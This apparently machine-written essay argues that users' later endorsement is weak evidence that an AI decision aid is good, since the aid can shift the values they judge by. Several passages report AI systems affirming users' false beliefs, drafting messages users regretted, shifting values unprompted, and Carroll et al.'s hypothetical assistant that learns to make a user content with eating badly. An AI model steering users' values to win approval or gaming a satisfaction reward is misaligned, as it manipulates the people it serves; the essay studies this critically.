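# The self-ratification problem: why later endorsement can mislead as a measure of AI decision aids

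## Later endorsement as a test of an AI aid

Later endorsement is a person's judgment, after making a choice and reflecting on it, that the choice was right. Evaluators can use it to test an AI aid, meaning an AI system that a person uses to think through or make a decision. They wait a few weeks or months, ask users whether they stand by their choices, and rate the aid as good to the extent that users do. The self-ratification problem is that talking a decision through with an aid can change what a person cares about, and the person will then judge the decision by the changed values. Such approval is partly an effect of the aid, so it is poor evidence that the aid is good.

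Suppose Ruth, a civil engineer, gets an offer of a better-paid job in a city four hours away from her elderly parents. She spends three evenings talking it over with a chatbot. The chatbot asks what she wants from the next ten years, helps her work out the rent, and suggests that her worry about her parents sounds more like guilt than love. She takes the job. Six months later, the chatbot's developer sends her a questionnaire asking whether it was the right decision and whether she would make it again. Ruth answers yes to both, and the developer records a success.

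### Why the test appeals

An evaluator has no record of the correct job for Ruth, because correctness depends partly on how much she cares about money, work and her parents. By contrast, a pathologist can check a diagnosis against a biopsy, and a programmer can run the code. The evaluator needs another measure, and the most readily available ones have serious faults.

One measure is engagement, the time people spend with a product and how often they come back. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), a research note on AI tools for better decisions, grants that a social media feed tuned for engagement does in some sense track what its users want, but objects that people often would not endorse spending their attention that way. A career chatbot tuned for engagement could score very well on this measure by keeping Ruth undecided.

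Instant ratings are another possible test of an AI aid. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation leads users to form false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't authentically their own, or act against their values. Even the most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms got a thumbs-up more often than average. The comparison is loose, because users were rating whole conversations and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply. Still, if users found this sort of help unpleasant, we would expect lower ratings.

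In about fifty cases in the main sample, some of those users sent partners, relatives or exes messages that Claude had drafted or coached, and many regretted it immediately. One said, "It wasn't me." A rating taken just before they sent the messages would have missed this regret, which is a good argument for asking later.

Expert scoring has a different drawback because the grade depends on the expert's values. A career counsellor who thinks that adult children should live near their parents will grade Ruth's choice differently from one who thinks that people should move to where they can develop their talents. Sharma and colleagues treat values as "something that each person must discover for themselves", and on that view an outside grader should not decide whether Ruth chose well. Later endorsement lets Ruth weigh the considerations by her own values. Nudge theorists similarly judge an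 intervention by whether it leaves people better off "as judged by themselves".

### Endorsement in philosophy

The idea that reflective approval carries special authority predates chatbots. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that the capacity to have desires about their own desires sets persons apart. Two drug addicts may feel the same craving. One wishes that it would not move him and feels overpowered by something foreign when he gives in, while the other is content to be moved by it. Frankfurt used the term "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to lead to action. On his account, the contented addict has made the craving his own in a way that the reluctant one has not.

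Christine Korsgaard gave reflection a larger role in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). Human beings can step back from an impulse and ask whether it gives them a reason to act, and for Korsgaard it does so only if they endorse it on reflection. People answer from their practical identities, her term for the descriptions under which they value themselves, such as being somebody's daughter or an engineer.

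Both philosophers were describing a person's relation to a motive at the time of acting. Evaluators who rely on a follow-up questionnaire give the same authority to an endorsement made months later, after the aid has had its effect. The delay matters a good deal on Korsgaard's account, because if three evenings of conversation lead Ruth to think of herself less as a daughter and more as an engineer, they have changed the identity from which she will answer.

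### Who relies on it now

Forethought builds its whole proposal around later endorsement. The note opens with the claim that near-term AI could help people make "decisions they'd endorse", and it sketches five kinds of tool to that end:

- recommender systems that aim at what users will be glad to have seen weeks later;
- tutors that fit a course of study to one learner;
- briefing systems that lay out the considerations and trade-offs in a decision;
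- coaches for reflection;
- "guardian angels" that step in when a user is about to do something regrettable, such as sending a furious email.

According to the note, the guardian angel "optimizes for endorsement later, not momentary impulse". Users would rate the recommender's items a few days after seeing them. Forethought also says that "retrospective measurement", in which people assess a tool's impact after careful reflection, could make a dedicated tool better than an ordinary chatbot.

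Forethought suggests that a reflection coach could help someone decide whether to take a new job that would mean moving cities, which is almost exactly Ruth's question. The coach is supposed to help a user separate "what I want" from "what I think I should want". Good friends and therapists provide this valuable service too, but in providing it the coach works directly on the values by which the user will later judge it. Ruth could end up satisfied whether the coach sorted her motives correctly or talked her out of some of them. Forethought warns of "fallen angels", related tools that constrain or manipulate people's choices, and concedes that people may struggle to judge in retrospect which content was useful to them. It does not consider that a well-meant tool could change the judgment its users rely on to evaluate it.

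*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave, uses a similar idea. It says that Claude should avoid fostering reliance on itself when this is against a person's genuine interest, and it gives a criterion: "Acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection". For example, relying on Claude for a piece of code is acceptable if the person has no wish to learn how to write it. The case is different if they have said that they want to improve their own skills. Claude can also provide emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

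The word "would" means that Claude has to predict, during the conversation, what the person would approve of after thinking about it. The sentence also doesn't specify which version of the person does the thinking. This hardly matters for a request for code. But someone who has relied on Claude for emotional support every night for a year might reach a different view on reflection than they would have at the start of the year, and Claude may have influenced the later view.

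OpenAI is more guarded. It presented a new version of its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* on October 29, 2026. According to a passage of the new text quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think more deliberately. For example, a user might, on reflection, regret an angry email. The model should raise such points and help the user reflect, but it must not act on its own forecast of the user's verdict as though the user had already given it. OpenAI therefore uses expected endorsement to guide what the model mentions, but not to decide for the user. This limits what a model may do based on a guess, but it doesn't prevent the model's own prompting from steering the user's reflection.

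### How researchers measure it

The simplest measure is to ask people whether they would choose the same again. Researchers also ask how satisfied people are with their choice. Medicine has the most developed instruments, because doctors increasingly share decisions with patients and want to know how the patients feel about them afterwards. Brehaut, O'Connor and colleagues (2003) could find no validated tool for this, so they made one, which they describe in *Validation of a Decision Regret Scale*. The scale measures "distress or remorse" after a healthcare decision, according to *Decision Regret Scale*, the Ottawa Hospital Research Institute's page for its users. It is now the most widely used instrument of its kind, according to *Relationship between decision regret, anxiety, and depression in surrogate decision-makers*, a 2026 paper on surrogates for patients with severe brain injuries.

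The scale consists of five statements, which *More primary care patients regret health decisions if they experienced decisional conflict* lists together with the scoring. In substance they are:

1. The decision was right.
2. I have regrets about the choice.
3. Faced with the decision again, I would choose the same way.
4. The choice harmed me badly.
5. The decision was wise.

Respondents answer each statement from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree). The researcher subtracts 1 from each answer and multiplies by 25 to convert it to a scale from 0 to 100, then reverses the scores for statements 2 and 4 so that a higher number always means more regret, and averages the five. Suppose Ruth agrees that the decision was right and wise (25 points each), disagrees that she regrets it (75, reversed to 25), strongly agrees that she would do it again (0) and strongly disagrees that it did her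 much harm (100, reversed to 0). Her score is 75 divided by 5, or 15. There is no standard cutoff, but *People Living with Chronic Pain Experience a High Prevalence of Decision Regret* reports that researchers commonly take a score above 25 as a sign of important regret, and Ruth's score is well below that.

Brehaut and colleagues had no independent measure of regret, so they checked whether their scale correlated with related measures. *Assessing decision regret in caregivers of deceased German people with cancer* gives the results for the original scale. As expected, people with more regret tended to be less satisfied, with correlations from −0.40 to −0.67 on a satisfaction questionnaire. They also tended to feel more conflicted about the decision (0.31 to 0.52). The correlation with overall quality of life was weaker (−0.25 to −0.30).

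These checks support the claim that the scale measures regret. They could not reveal a change in a patient's values, because the patient answers both the regret and satisfaction questionnaires with the same values in mind. If those values have changed, both scores change together and the correlation stays just as strong. The original validation also did not assess test-retest reliability, which is whether the same person gives a similar answer on a second occasion.

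Other instruments include approval in their definition of a good decision. The full version of OHRI's *Decisional Conflict Scale* counts satisfaction with the choice as one sign of effective decision making, alongside feeling that the choice is informed and fits one's values. For all of these signs, people report how their own decision feels to them.

### Three questions in one answer

Ruth's yes could mean that she thinks the choice was good, that she found the aid helpful, or that she is glad to have been influenced in this way. Surveys tend to combine these judgments, which can easily differ.

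Whether Ruth's choice was good depends on how the new job compares with staying where she was, which may have nothing to do with the aid. She might have almost decided before she opened the chatbot, in which case the job could be excellent even though the three evenings were a waste of time. To tell whether the aid helped, she would have to compare her decision with the one she would have made without it, which she never saw. The aid could also have helped even if the choice turned out badly, for example if it explained the risks fairly and her new employer still went bankrupt.

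Being glad of the chatbot's influence is also different from being glad of the choice. Suppose Ruth learns that a recruitment agency paid the developer to make the chatbot steer users towards accepting offers. She may still like her job and even agree that the chatbot cleared her head, yet object to what it did. The constitution's line about reliance that a person would endorse is closest to this kind of approval. The Decision Regret Scale covers only the choice, and a thumbs-up doesn't show what the person approves of.

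Even when people are asked only about the choice itself, their regret scores reflect other things. Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025), in *Would I regret being different?*, asked people online to imagine being a new employee at a consulting firm who turns for help either to a senior analyst or to an AI tool. In every version, a client complained that the report was poor. Participants then filled in the Decision Regret Scale as the employee. They reported more regret when the employee had used the AI instead of the analyst, and when the employee had gone against the usual practice in the office. The extra regret over using AI was smaller when AI was the office norm. Some of this may be sensible inference, since what colleagues do is some evidence of what works, but the scores varied with the office norm even though the bad result was always the same. A developer might therefore see regret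 fall just because its aid had become popular.

### The problem

A person's standard is the set of values, weights and concepts by which they judge a choice. When Ruth opened the chatbot, she put living near her parents above salary, and that was part of her prior standard, the one she held before using the aid. By the third evening she was calling the pull of her parents guilt and ranking professional growth first. The move may have been a mistake by her prior standard, but it was right by her new one, which is the standard she has when the questionnaire arrives. This is self-ratification, in which a user approves of an aid partly because the aid changed the standard by which they judge it. It can happen without anyone lying or meaning harm, and it does not show that Ruth chose wrongly. She may really have been mistaking guilt for love, and the chatbot may have helped her see it, but her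 answers would be the same if it had not. Scholars discuss self-ratification under other names. Philosophers write about adaptive preferences and manipulation, health researchers about response shift, and computer scientists about systems that change their users' preferences.

Sharma and colleagues found something close to this in the conversations they studied. Besides the users who regretted their messages, they describe about fifty cases in which people came to believe conspiracy theories or other distorted stories that Claude had affirmed, and appeared to act on them, in some cases by ending relationships. Most of these users said they still believed the stories and expressed no regret. In the sample of rated interactions, users also gave a thumbs-up more often than average when there were signs that they had adopted a false belief. A follow-up survey might well have found these people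 content with what they did. These were beliefs about facts, which an outsider can at least check. The researchers found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgments in the main sample. They warn against reading much into this, because their method depended on users recognising the harm and mentioning it in the same conversation, and someone whose values have shifted may see no harm to mention.

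## How an aid can shape the standard by which it is judged

A conversation with an AI aid can change both what a person chooses and the standard they later use to judge that choice. Without the chatbot, Ruth might have turned the job down and stayed near her parents. Her answer to the developer's questionnaire depends on both her choice and her standard, but the developer only wants to know whether the chatbot led her to a better choice.

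People can change how they rate something even when it stays the same. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two language models without knowing which models wrote them. Visitors can pick a winner, call a tie or vote that both answers are bad. The researchers kept only votes on fixed versions of models, yet for the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%. The share rose among returning voters too, so more demanding newcomers can't be the whole explanation. Chen and colleagues think people's expectations rose as AI in general improved, which made unchanged models look worse.

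In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the voters' ranking of the models stayed stable, and only their threshold for an acceptable answer had moved. An aid can create a harder problem for an evaluator by changing the ranking itself. If it changes how much a person cares about money compared with family, it can reverse their ranking of two jobs. Asking which job is better, instead of how good the chosen one is, then doesn't help.

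The choice can also change the standard by itself. Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak (2004), in *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, asked 80 students to rate features of possible jobs, such as a short commute or a private office, and to say how much each kind of feature mattered. The students then chose between two offers. The experimenters put one employer in a lively part of town and the other in a dull industrial area, and swapped the locations for half the students. When a firm named Splendor had the lively location, 92% of students took its offer, and when the rival firm had it, 72% took the rival's. Afterwards, the students looked more favourably on the other features of the job they had chosen, and less favourably on those of the job they had rejected. They also tended to give more importance to whatever their chosen job was good at, even though a lively neighbourhood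 has no bearing on whether a short commute is worth having.

An aid that sways a person's choice may thereby lead them to change their standards, even if it never mentions values. But people's standards also change after choices they make without an aid, so an evaluator can't attribute the whole change to the aid.

### A worked example

In the classical model of choice that Simon and colleagues were testing, a person scores each option on each feature, multiplies each score by the weight they give that feature, and adds up the results. Researchers can use the weights to calculate how much of a reported gain comes from a change in the person's standard.

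Suppose Martin has two job offers. Job A scores 8 out of 10 on pay and 3 on free time, while job B scores 4 and 8. Martin starts by weighting pay at 0.7 and free time at 0.3, so job A is worth 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 3 = 6.5 to him and job B is worth 5.2. He talks it over with an AI aid, which steers him to job B. During the conversation, his weights shift to 0.4 for pay and 0.6 for free time.

| | Prior weights (0.7 and 0.3) | New weights (0.4 and 0.6) |
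|---|---|---|
| Job A | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| Job B | 5.2 | 6.4 |
| Gain from taking B instead of A | −1.3 | +1.4 |

When the developer asks him later, Martin reports a gain of 1.4. By his prior standard he has lost 1.3. The two figures fit together like this:

reported gain = gain by the prior standard + change of standard

1.4 = −1.3 + 2.7

The 2.7 comes entirely from the change in weights, since the jobs themselves are the same. Job B is 5 points ahead on free time, which now has 0.3 more weight, and that adds 1.5. It is 4 points behind on pay, which now has 0.3 less weight, and that adds another 1.2.

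A smaller shift would also have reversed his verdict. Martin prefers job B when his weight on pay falls below five ninths, or about 0.56. At a weight of 0.5, he would report a gain of 0.5.

The equation is true by definition, so it can't show that any real aid has moved anyone's weights. But it does show why an evaluator needs to know what users' weights were beforehand. Suppose a second user, Priya, has the same two offers but held weights of 0.4 and 0.6 all along. She was about to take job A out of habit, and the aid helped her notice that job B suited her better. She also reports a gain of 1.4, all of it a gain by her prior standard. The developer receives the same answer from both users and can't tell them apart from that answer alone.

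A change of standard can also count against an aid. If Martin's weights had changed in the same way but he had taken job A, he would have reported a loss of 1.4 despite gaining 1.3 by his prior standard. An aid that recommends what people want now, while teaching them to want something else, will tend to leave them with regrets.

Some of the 2.7 might have arisen without the aid, since people's values change over six months anyway. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes to measure a system's influence as the distance between the preferences a person would be expected to have under that system and those they would have under a reference policy, which serves as the baseline. Suppose Martin's daughter was born that spring, and this alone would have moved his weights to 0.6 and 0.4. By those weights job B is only 0.4 worse than job A, so 0.9 of the change would have happened anyway and the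 aid accounts for the other 1.8. But nobody can observe what Martin's weights would have been without the aid, and it isn't always obvious which baseline is fair.

Real standards are also more complicated than a pair of weights. An aid might leave Martin's weights unchanged but persuade him to score three evenings a week at home as dreadful rather than tolerable. An aid might also introduce a new concept. When Ruth's chatbot suggested that her worry about her parents was guilt, it reclassified a consideration, and her prior standard had no separate entry for guilt to compare with the new one. The equation still describes these cases, but an evaluator would struggle to assign numbers to its terms.

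### What a yes is worth as evidence

An evaluator can treat an endorsement as evidence by asking how much more likely it would be if the aid were good than if it were bad. Suppose the evaluator initially considers the two equally likely. If 90% of users endorse their choices after using a good aid and 30% do so after using a bad one, one endorsement raises the probability that the aid is good from 50% to 75% (0.90 / (0.90 + 0.30)). If the bad aid is persuasive and 85% of its users endorse their choices, one endorsement raises the probability only to about 51% (0.90 / (0.90 + 0.85)).

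Good aids get 90% approval in both cases, so an evaluator can't tell much about an aid's quality from a high approval rate alone. They also need to know how many people would have approved of a bad aid, and developers seldom have a deliberately bad one to test.

A larger survey is of limited help. If the evaluator knew that users endorse good aids exactly 90% of the time and bad aids exactly 85% of the time, then 90 endorsements from 100 users would raise the probability that the aid is good to about 75%. The evaluator would need a hundred answers to learn what they could learn from one in the easier case. In practice, the evaluator doesn't know the rate for bad aids. If a persuasive bad aid could also reach 90%, even a million answers wouldn't distinguish it from a good one.

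Michael Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me* (2010), discusses the extreme case, in which the evidence would look favourable whatever the truth was. He imagines a King who wants to know whether a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The King orders the jester to tell true stories of his conquests if he is one, and to invent convincing stories if he isn't. The jester's stories all happen to be true, but the King learns nothing from them, because he would have heard similar stories either way. Titelbaum draws on an old principle: "If an investigation can't undermine a conclusion, it can't support it either."

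A developer whose aid could get any user to endorse any choice would be in the King's position. Actual aids don't have that power. Some of the Claude users whom Sharma and colleagues studied almost immediately regretted the messages they had sent, so users do sometimes answer no. A no is also informative, since in the example with the persuasive aid it would lower the probability that the aid is good from 50% to 40%.

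### Checking a source against itself

Thomas Reid described a similar mistake in *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (1785). He thought it absurd to use reasoning to prove that human reason is trustworthy, and compared it to settling whether a man is honest by asking him.

Alston's *Epistemic Circularity* (1986) analyzes this kind of argument. Suppose you believe there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, and I look and find that you are right. We could collect thousands of such checks and conclude that sense perception is highly reliable, but every check would depend on someone's senses. We would have to rely on perception to accept the argument's premises, even though "perception is reliable" isn't one of them, as it would be in an ordinary circular argument. Alston nevertheless thought that such an argument could justify its conclusion if perception was reliable. The Internet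 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* reports that he later conceded that a believer in crystal balls could say the same about crystal-ball gazing.

Roxanne, in an example by Jonathan Vogel (2000), is closer to a developer with a questionnaire. She doesn't know whether her car's fuel gauge works. On Monday it reads "full", so she believes that the tank is full and notes that the gauge was right. On Tuesday it reads a quarter full, and she does the same. After a few weeks she has a perfect record and concludes that the gauge is reliable, though she would have compiled the same record with a broken gauge. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning bootstrapping.

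They disagree about where she goes wrong. Many think she may trust the gauge about the petrol but may not use its readings as evidence that it is reliable. Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, argues that there is nothing especially bad about this last step. In his view, Roxanne goes wrong on the first day, by trusting a gauge she has no reason to think reliable. If we apply Barnett's diagnosis to Ruth's chatbot, the developer goes wrong with the first questionnaire, by counting Ruth's yes as a sound verdict without any reason to think the chatbot left her judgment sound. Adding up thousands of such answers doesn't correct the mistake.

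Kim (2026), in *Can an AI Evaluate a Mind It Has Already Helped Change?*, describes the same difficulty in AI systems that infer people's mental states. A system infers from someone's language that they are anxious, and this affects the questions it asks and the explanations it offers. Later, the person describes themselves as anxious. The system may have been right from the start, or it may have made the person anxious or taught them to describe an unchanged feeling in its terms. Kim calls this problem "post-deployment criterion endogeneity", meaning that the system helped produce the evidence against which evaluators check it.

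Ruth's endorsement is weak evidence, unlike Roxanne's record, which is no evidence at all. Roxanne's method can never turn up an error, because she gets her beliefs about the tank from the gauge. Ruth gets only some of her values from the chatbot. Her upbringing, her friends or her six months of experience in the new city could lead her to say that she made a mistake.

An AI aid is also much easier to check than perception. Alston calls a source of belief "basic" if every otherwise convincing argument for its reliability has to use premises drawn from that source. Perception and memory are plausibly basic, so we have to accept some circularity about them. An AI aid isn't basic, because we can check it against evidence gathered without it. Before Ruth opened the chatbot, the developer could have asked her what she cared about. The developer could also have shown her two options to people who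 had never used the chatbot.

The last difference makes Ruth's case harder. Roxanne's gauge doesn't affect how much petrol is in the tank, and she could measure the petrol with a dipstick. A conversation can change what Ruth cares about, and what is good for her may depend partly on what she cares about. If so, the chatbot may have made the new job the right one for her by changing her, and she has no independent way to check whether it did.

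### Errors that a better survey would fix

Survey researchers worry about several other reasons people give misleading answers about their decisions. Martin may have forgotten how much more job A paid. He may say yes because he liked the chatbot and doesn't want to be rude to the people who made it. Or he may not know that job B's employer is about to cut everyone's pay, in which case he is judging an outcome he has only partly seen.

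A careful developer could deal with all of this by showing Martin the original offer letters, making the questionnaire anonymous and telling him everything about how the two jobs turned out. Martin would then know that job A scores 8 and 3 and that job B scores 4 and 8. He would still say, sincerely and correctly by his current weights, that he is 1.4 better off. Martin reports his opinion accurately, but the developer is wrong to treat it as a measure of how much the aid helped.

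Reminding Martin of his old weights wouldn't remove the problem either. He could redo the sum with them, agree that he would once have preferred job A, and add that he used to care too much about money.

When a developer compares two aids, equal politeness from users raises both scores by the same amount, so the comparison is still fair. A change in users' standards doesn't cancel out this way. If two aids lead their users to equally good choices by the users' prior standards, but one also persuades users to value whatever they chose, that aid will get the better score.

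In practice these errors can be hard to separate from a changed standard. Kim points out that someone may adopt an AI system's description of them without feeling any differently. Ruth might tell the developer that she had been acting out of guilt, because the chatbot used that word, and still miss her parents just as much as before. Her vocabulary would have changed, perhaps without any change in her weights, and the developer could not tell these two kinds of change apart using a questionnaire that records only her words.

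### No intent to manipulate

Martin's weights could change even if that was not a goal of the aid or its developer. An aid that lists considerations has to put some of them first and describe some at greater length, and the user may then give those more weight.

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could shift people's values without being instructed to. The study asked 200 American adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas. For one of the dilemmas, some participants first spent up to ten minutes talking to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers instructed the models to act as thinking partners and not to recommend a decision or argue for any value. The instructions named no values. The other participants read a fixed text of considerations written by the same models. Everyone then filled in a standard values questionnaire.

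Participants who had talked to a chatbot gave more priority to personal interests, relative to their ties and duties to others, than those who had read the text. The difference was between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations, depending on the model, and came mostly from values related to personal success and power. All three models shifted people's priorities in roughly the same direction. Participants' opinions of their chatbot did not predict whose priorities had shifted, so a developer could not find the affected users by asking who liked or trusted its product.

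The shift had largely disappeared by the next dilemma, which participants handled without AI. If an aid changes someone's values for an hour and they accept a job in that hour, they will judge the job six months later by something close to their prior standard, and they may well regret it. A follow-up survey would then record that regret. Self-ratification requires a change that lasts until the person is asked to judge the decision. Rahman and colleagues show that an aid with no agenda can start such a change, but not that it would persist.

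A developer can also create the incentive without meaning to. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The developer has trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her health worries works better than nagging her. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling content about it. She endorses the assistant's influence, which would have horrified her at the start.

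### The prior standard can be wrong

The −1.3 is a loss by the standard Martin used to hold, but that standard may have been a bad one. That loss is therefore not necessarily a truer measure of his decision than the +1.4.

Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose AI system can expose him to conspiracy theories. At first Bob would want the system never to do this, but once he had become a conspiracy theorist, he would want it to do so always. They call such a situation "normatively ambiguous" because no way for the system to behave is best by every standard that Bob might come to hold. Most people will side with the original Bob, but Carroll and colleagues observe that the same mathematics can describe a different story in which the influence seems welcome.

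The same is true of Martin. Suppose he gave pay a weight of 0.7 because his father had always measured people by their salaries, and Martin had spent years missing his children's bedtimes without asking himself why. The aid asked him why, and he thought about it. Or suppose job B's employer had paid for the aid. The scores, the weights and the 2.7 are the same in both cases. The decomposition measures how far Martin's standard moved in favour of his choice, but whether he learned something depends on what caused it to move.

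Always using the prior standard would also cause problems. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, whose therapy chatbot learns his preferences at the start and tries to satisfy them from then on. Charlie begins with unhealthy patterns of thought that he endorses. The chatbot may encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. An evaluator who used Charlie's prior standard would still rate the chatbot highly.

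## Whether being glad afterwards shows the influence was good

Neither Martin's old weights nor his new ones are automatically right, so an evaluator has to decide how much his approval should count. Economists and philosophers have debated much the same question about governments that steer their citizens and parents who shape their children.

### "As judged by themselves"

A nudge steers people towards one option but leaves them free to choose another. Examples include reminders, warning labels and pension schemes that enrol staff unless they opt out. In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote that nudges should "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves". Sunstein's *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017) explains that the goal is people's welfare, and that their own judgments are a good but imperfect test of it. His model is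 the satnav, which finds the route but lets the driver pick the destination. A chatbot that worked like a satnav would have taken Ruth's wish to live near her parents as given and helped her plan around it.

The phrase doesn't specify when people should judge, or in what state of mind. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) interprets it as a question of whether the person, after the nudge, would approve if they had all the relevant evidence, unlimited time to think and no irrational habits of thought. He adds that we should ask whether they are glad of the nudge as well as the choice, because some people would rather make their own mistakes. Even these ideal conditions wouldn't undo a change in what Martin cares about.

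The economist Robert Sugden objected that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two meanings of the phrase. Sometimes they have in mind people who give in to temptation and know it. Sugden thinks the criterion makes sense for such people, but doubts that they are common. At other times the phrase seems to refer to "latent preferences", the ones people would reveal if they were fully informed and made no psychological errors. Sugden sees no good psychological evidence that people have a stable set of preferences underneath their errors. If they don't, planners who say they are serving latent preferences may just be relying on their own view of what is good for people.

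In response, Sunstein divides the cases into three classes. In the first, people already know what they want, and the nudge helps them get it. Luke has heart disease and wants to take his pills but forgets, so his doctor texts him reminders. In the second, people have trouble with self-control. Ted wishes he had never started smoking, and the gruesome pictures on cigarette packets make him quit. Both men wanted the result beforehand and are glad of it afterwards, so they would give the same answer whenever we asked them.

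To show that cases like Ted's are common, Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue with self-control, and 70% said they did. But his question began by telling them that many people believe they have such an issue, and Sugden pointed out that this was itself a classic nudge.

### Content with either plan

Sunstein's remaining class consists of people whose preferences come from the nudge. For example, Mary prefers whichever health plan the default rule puts her in, whether that is Bronze, which is cheap but has limited cover, or Gold, which costs more and covers more. Either way, she has no interest in switching. Thomas can't decide whether to have a risky operation. He agrees to it if his doctor recommends it and stresses how much he could lose by refusing, but he would also agree to refuse it if the doctor advised against it and stressed how much he could lose by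 going ahead.

Sunstein concedes that Mary will think herself better off whichever plan the planners choose for her, so they can't use the criterion to decide which default to set. He suggests that they look directly at people's welfare, or find out what well-informed people pick when they have to choose for themselves. However, he thinks the criterion still rules out some options. For example, Gretchen used to enjoy high-calorie lunches in her employer's cafeteria. After her employer moved the salads to the front, she started eating salads, and she enjoys them too. If she had disliked them, the new layout would have failed the criterion. Sunstein admits that it is not entirely comforting when a nudge meets the criterion by changing people's preferences, and he quotes the end of Orwell's *1984*, where Winston Smith loves Big Brother.

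Evaluators of AI aids could use later endorsement in the same limited way. If most of an aid's users regret their choices, that is a reason to reject the aid. But suppose one chatbot tends to encourage people like Ruth to move and another to stay, and 95% of each chatbot's users are later content with their choices. Later endorsement then gives no reason to prefer either chatbot.

Sugden doubts that people's contentment is even this stable. If Thomas reads a medical website that stresses the risks shortly before his operation, he may wish he had refused. Like his original decision, his later judgment depends on how someone has just presented the options to him, so we can't use it to decide how the doctor should have presented them. Likewise, Ruth might tell the developer that she made the right decision if she gets the questionnaire at work, but say the opposite if she gets it just after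 a phone call with her mother.

A nudge can also change someone's preferences for a good reason. Sunstein describes Jonathan, who liked talking on his phone while driving until he saw vivid warnings about it. Now he can't imagine why anyone would do something so dangerous. He is glad of the warnings only because they changed his mind, but they may have done so by showing him a real danger.

### When "I'll be glad I did it" is a good reason

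People often use the approval they expect to feel later as a guide to what they should do now. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes choosing one evening between working on a paper and going to a film. She concluded that she should work because she would be glad the next day if she did. That looks like good reasoning, but the same reasoning can go badly wrong. A fourteen-year-old girl who is thinking about having a baby can predict that she would love the child and would not wish she had waited, but it doesn't follow that she should have a baby at fourteen.

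Harman holds that the girl's later gladness would be neither irrational nor based on a factual mistake. The young mother may know that her life would have gone better if she had waited, and still reasonably prefer that her child exists, because she loves that child. Before she conceives, there is no child to love, so she doesn't yet have this reason.

Harman thinks the faulty inference relies on a principle she calls "Reflection for Desires". Suppose you reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference in the future, when you will be no worse at knowing the facts or judging what matters. According to the principle, you should have that preference now. A similar principle about beliefs is more plausible. Beliefs always aim at the truth, so you can treat your future self as an expert if you will be at least as well informed then as you are now. But what it is reasonable for you to prefer can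 change as you come to love different people or as your character changes.

The girl would be glad either way, since if she waited she would love the child she had later. Harman accepts that this shows the reasoning must go wrong somewhere, but it doesn't explain how. Having a baby at fourteen would still be a bad decision, even though we usually say that someone who will be happy with either option can't go wrong.

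Choosing the option that will make you gladder doesn't work either. Harman imagines a mother of four who can barely support her family and knows that a fifth child would leave them all considerably worse off. She would be intensely glad of the child if she had it, but only mildly glad that she had been sensible if she didn't. Developers could make a similar mistake if they compare two aids by how enthusiastic their users are. People who moved to a new city and fell in love there may give warmer answers than people who sensibly stayed put.

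Another of Harman's examples involves a change of values more directly. Someone who doesn't mind being a bit lazy, and who likes to challenge authority, considers joining the Army Reserves in peacetime. The army would make him tougher and more respectful of authority, and he would come to value these traits, so he can predict that he will be glad if he joins. Harman argues that this reason for enlisting fails in the same way as the girl's, though many people would find it a good one. Even if it is reasonable for him to prefer his new character once he is a soldier, that doesn't make it reasonable for him to prefer it before he enlists.

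The reasoning about the paper works because the fact that makes working the better choice, presumably that the paper will improve, is also what will make Harman glad. Her gladness is then a sign that she chose well. She thinks it usually is such a sign, so we can rely on it unless we know of something that undermines it. Her partial list of such defeaters is:

- the gladness would be unreasonable;
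- it would rest on misleading evidence;
- it would come from love for someone or attachment to them;
- it would come from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become.

The last two can easily apply to a decision like Ruth's, whether or not she used a chatbot. After six months she may have close friends in the city, and she may already find it hard to identify with the person she would have been at home. Her approval would be better evidence if the chatbot had helped her choose a washing machine, since owning one is unlikely to change who she is.

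### The clown whose father broke his legs

Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, asks when "you'll be glad I did it" can justify a decision made on someone else's behalf. Her main example comes from the journalist A. J. Liebling. An old clown, one of the last of the Fratellini family, explained on French television why there were so few good young clowns. He said that when he was a child his father, "bless him", had broken his legs so that he would walk comically. He regretted that people now disapproved of that sort of thing.

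Howard supposes that the father could have predicted his son's approval. Even so, that would not have justified what he did. But parents make children take piano lessons in the hope that they will be grateful later, and some philosophers treat this future approval as a kind of consent. Howard wants to explain why this reasoning seems acceptable for the piano but not for the legs.

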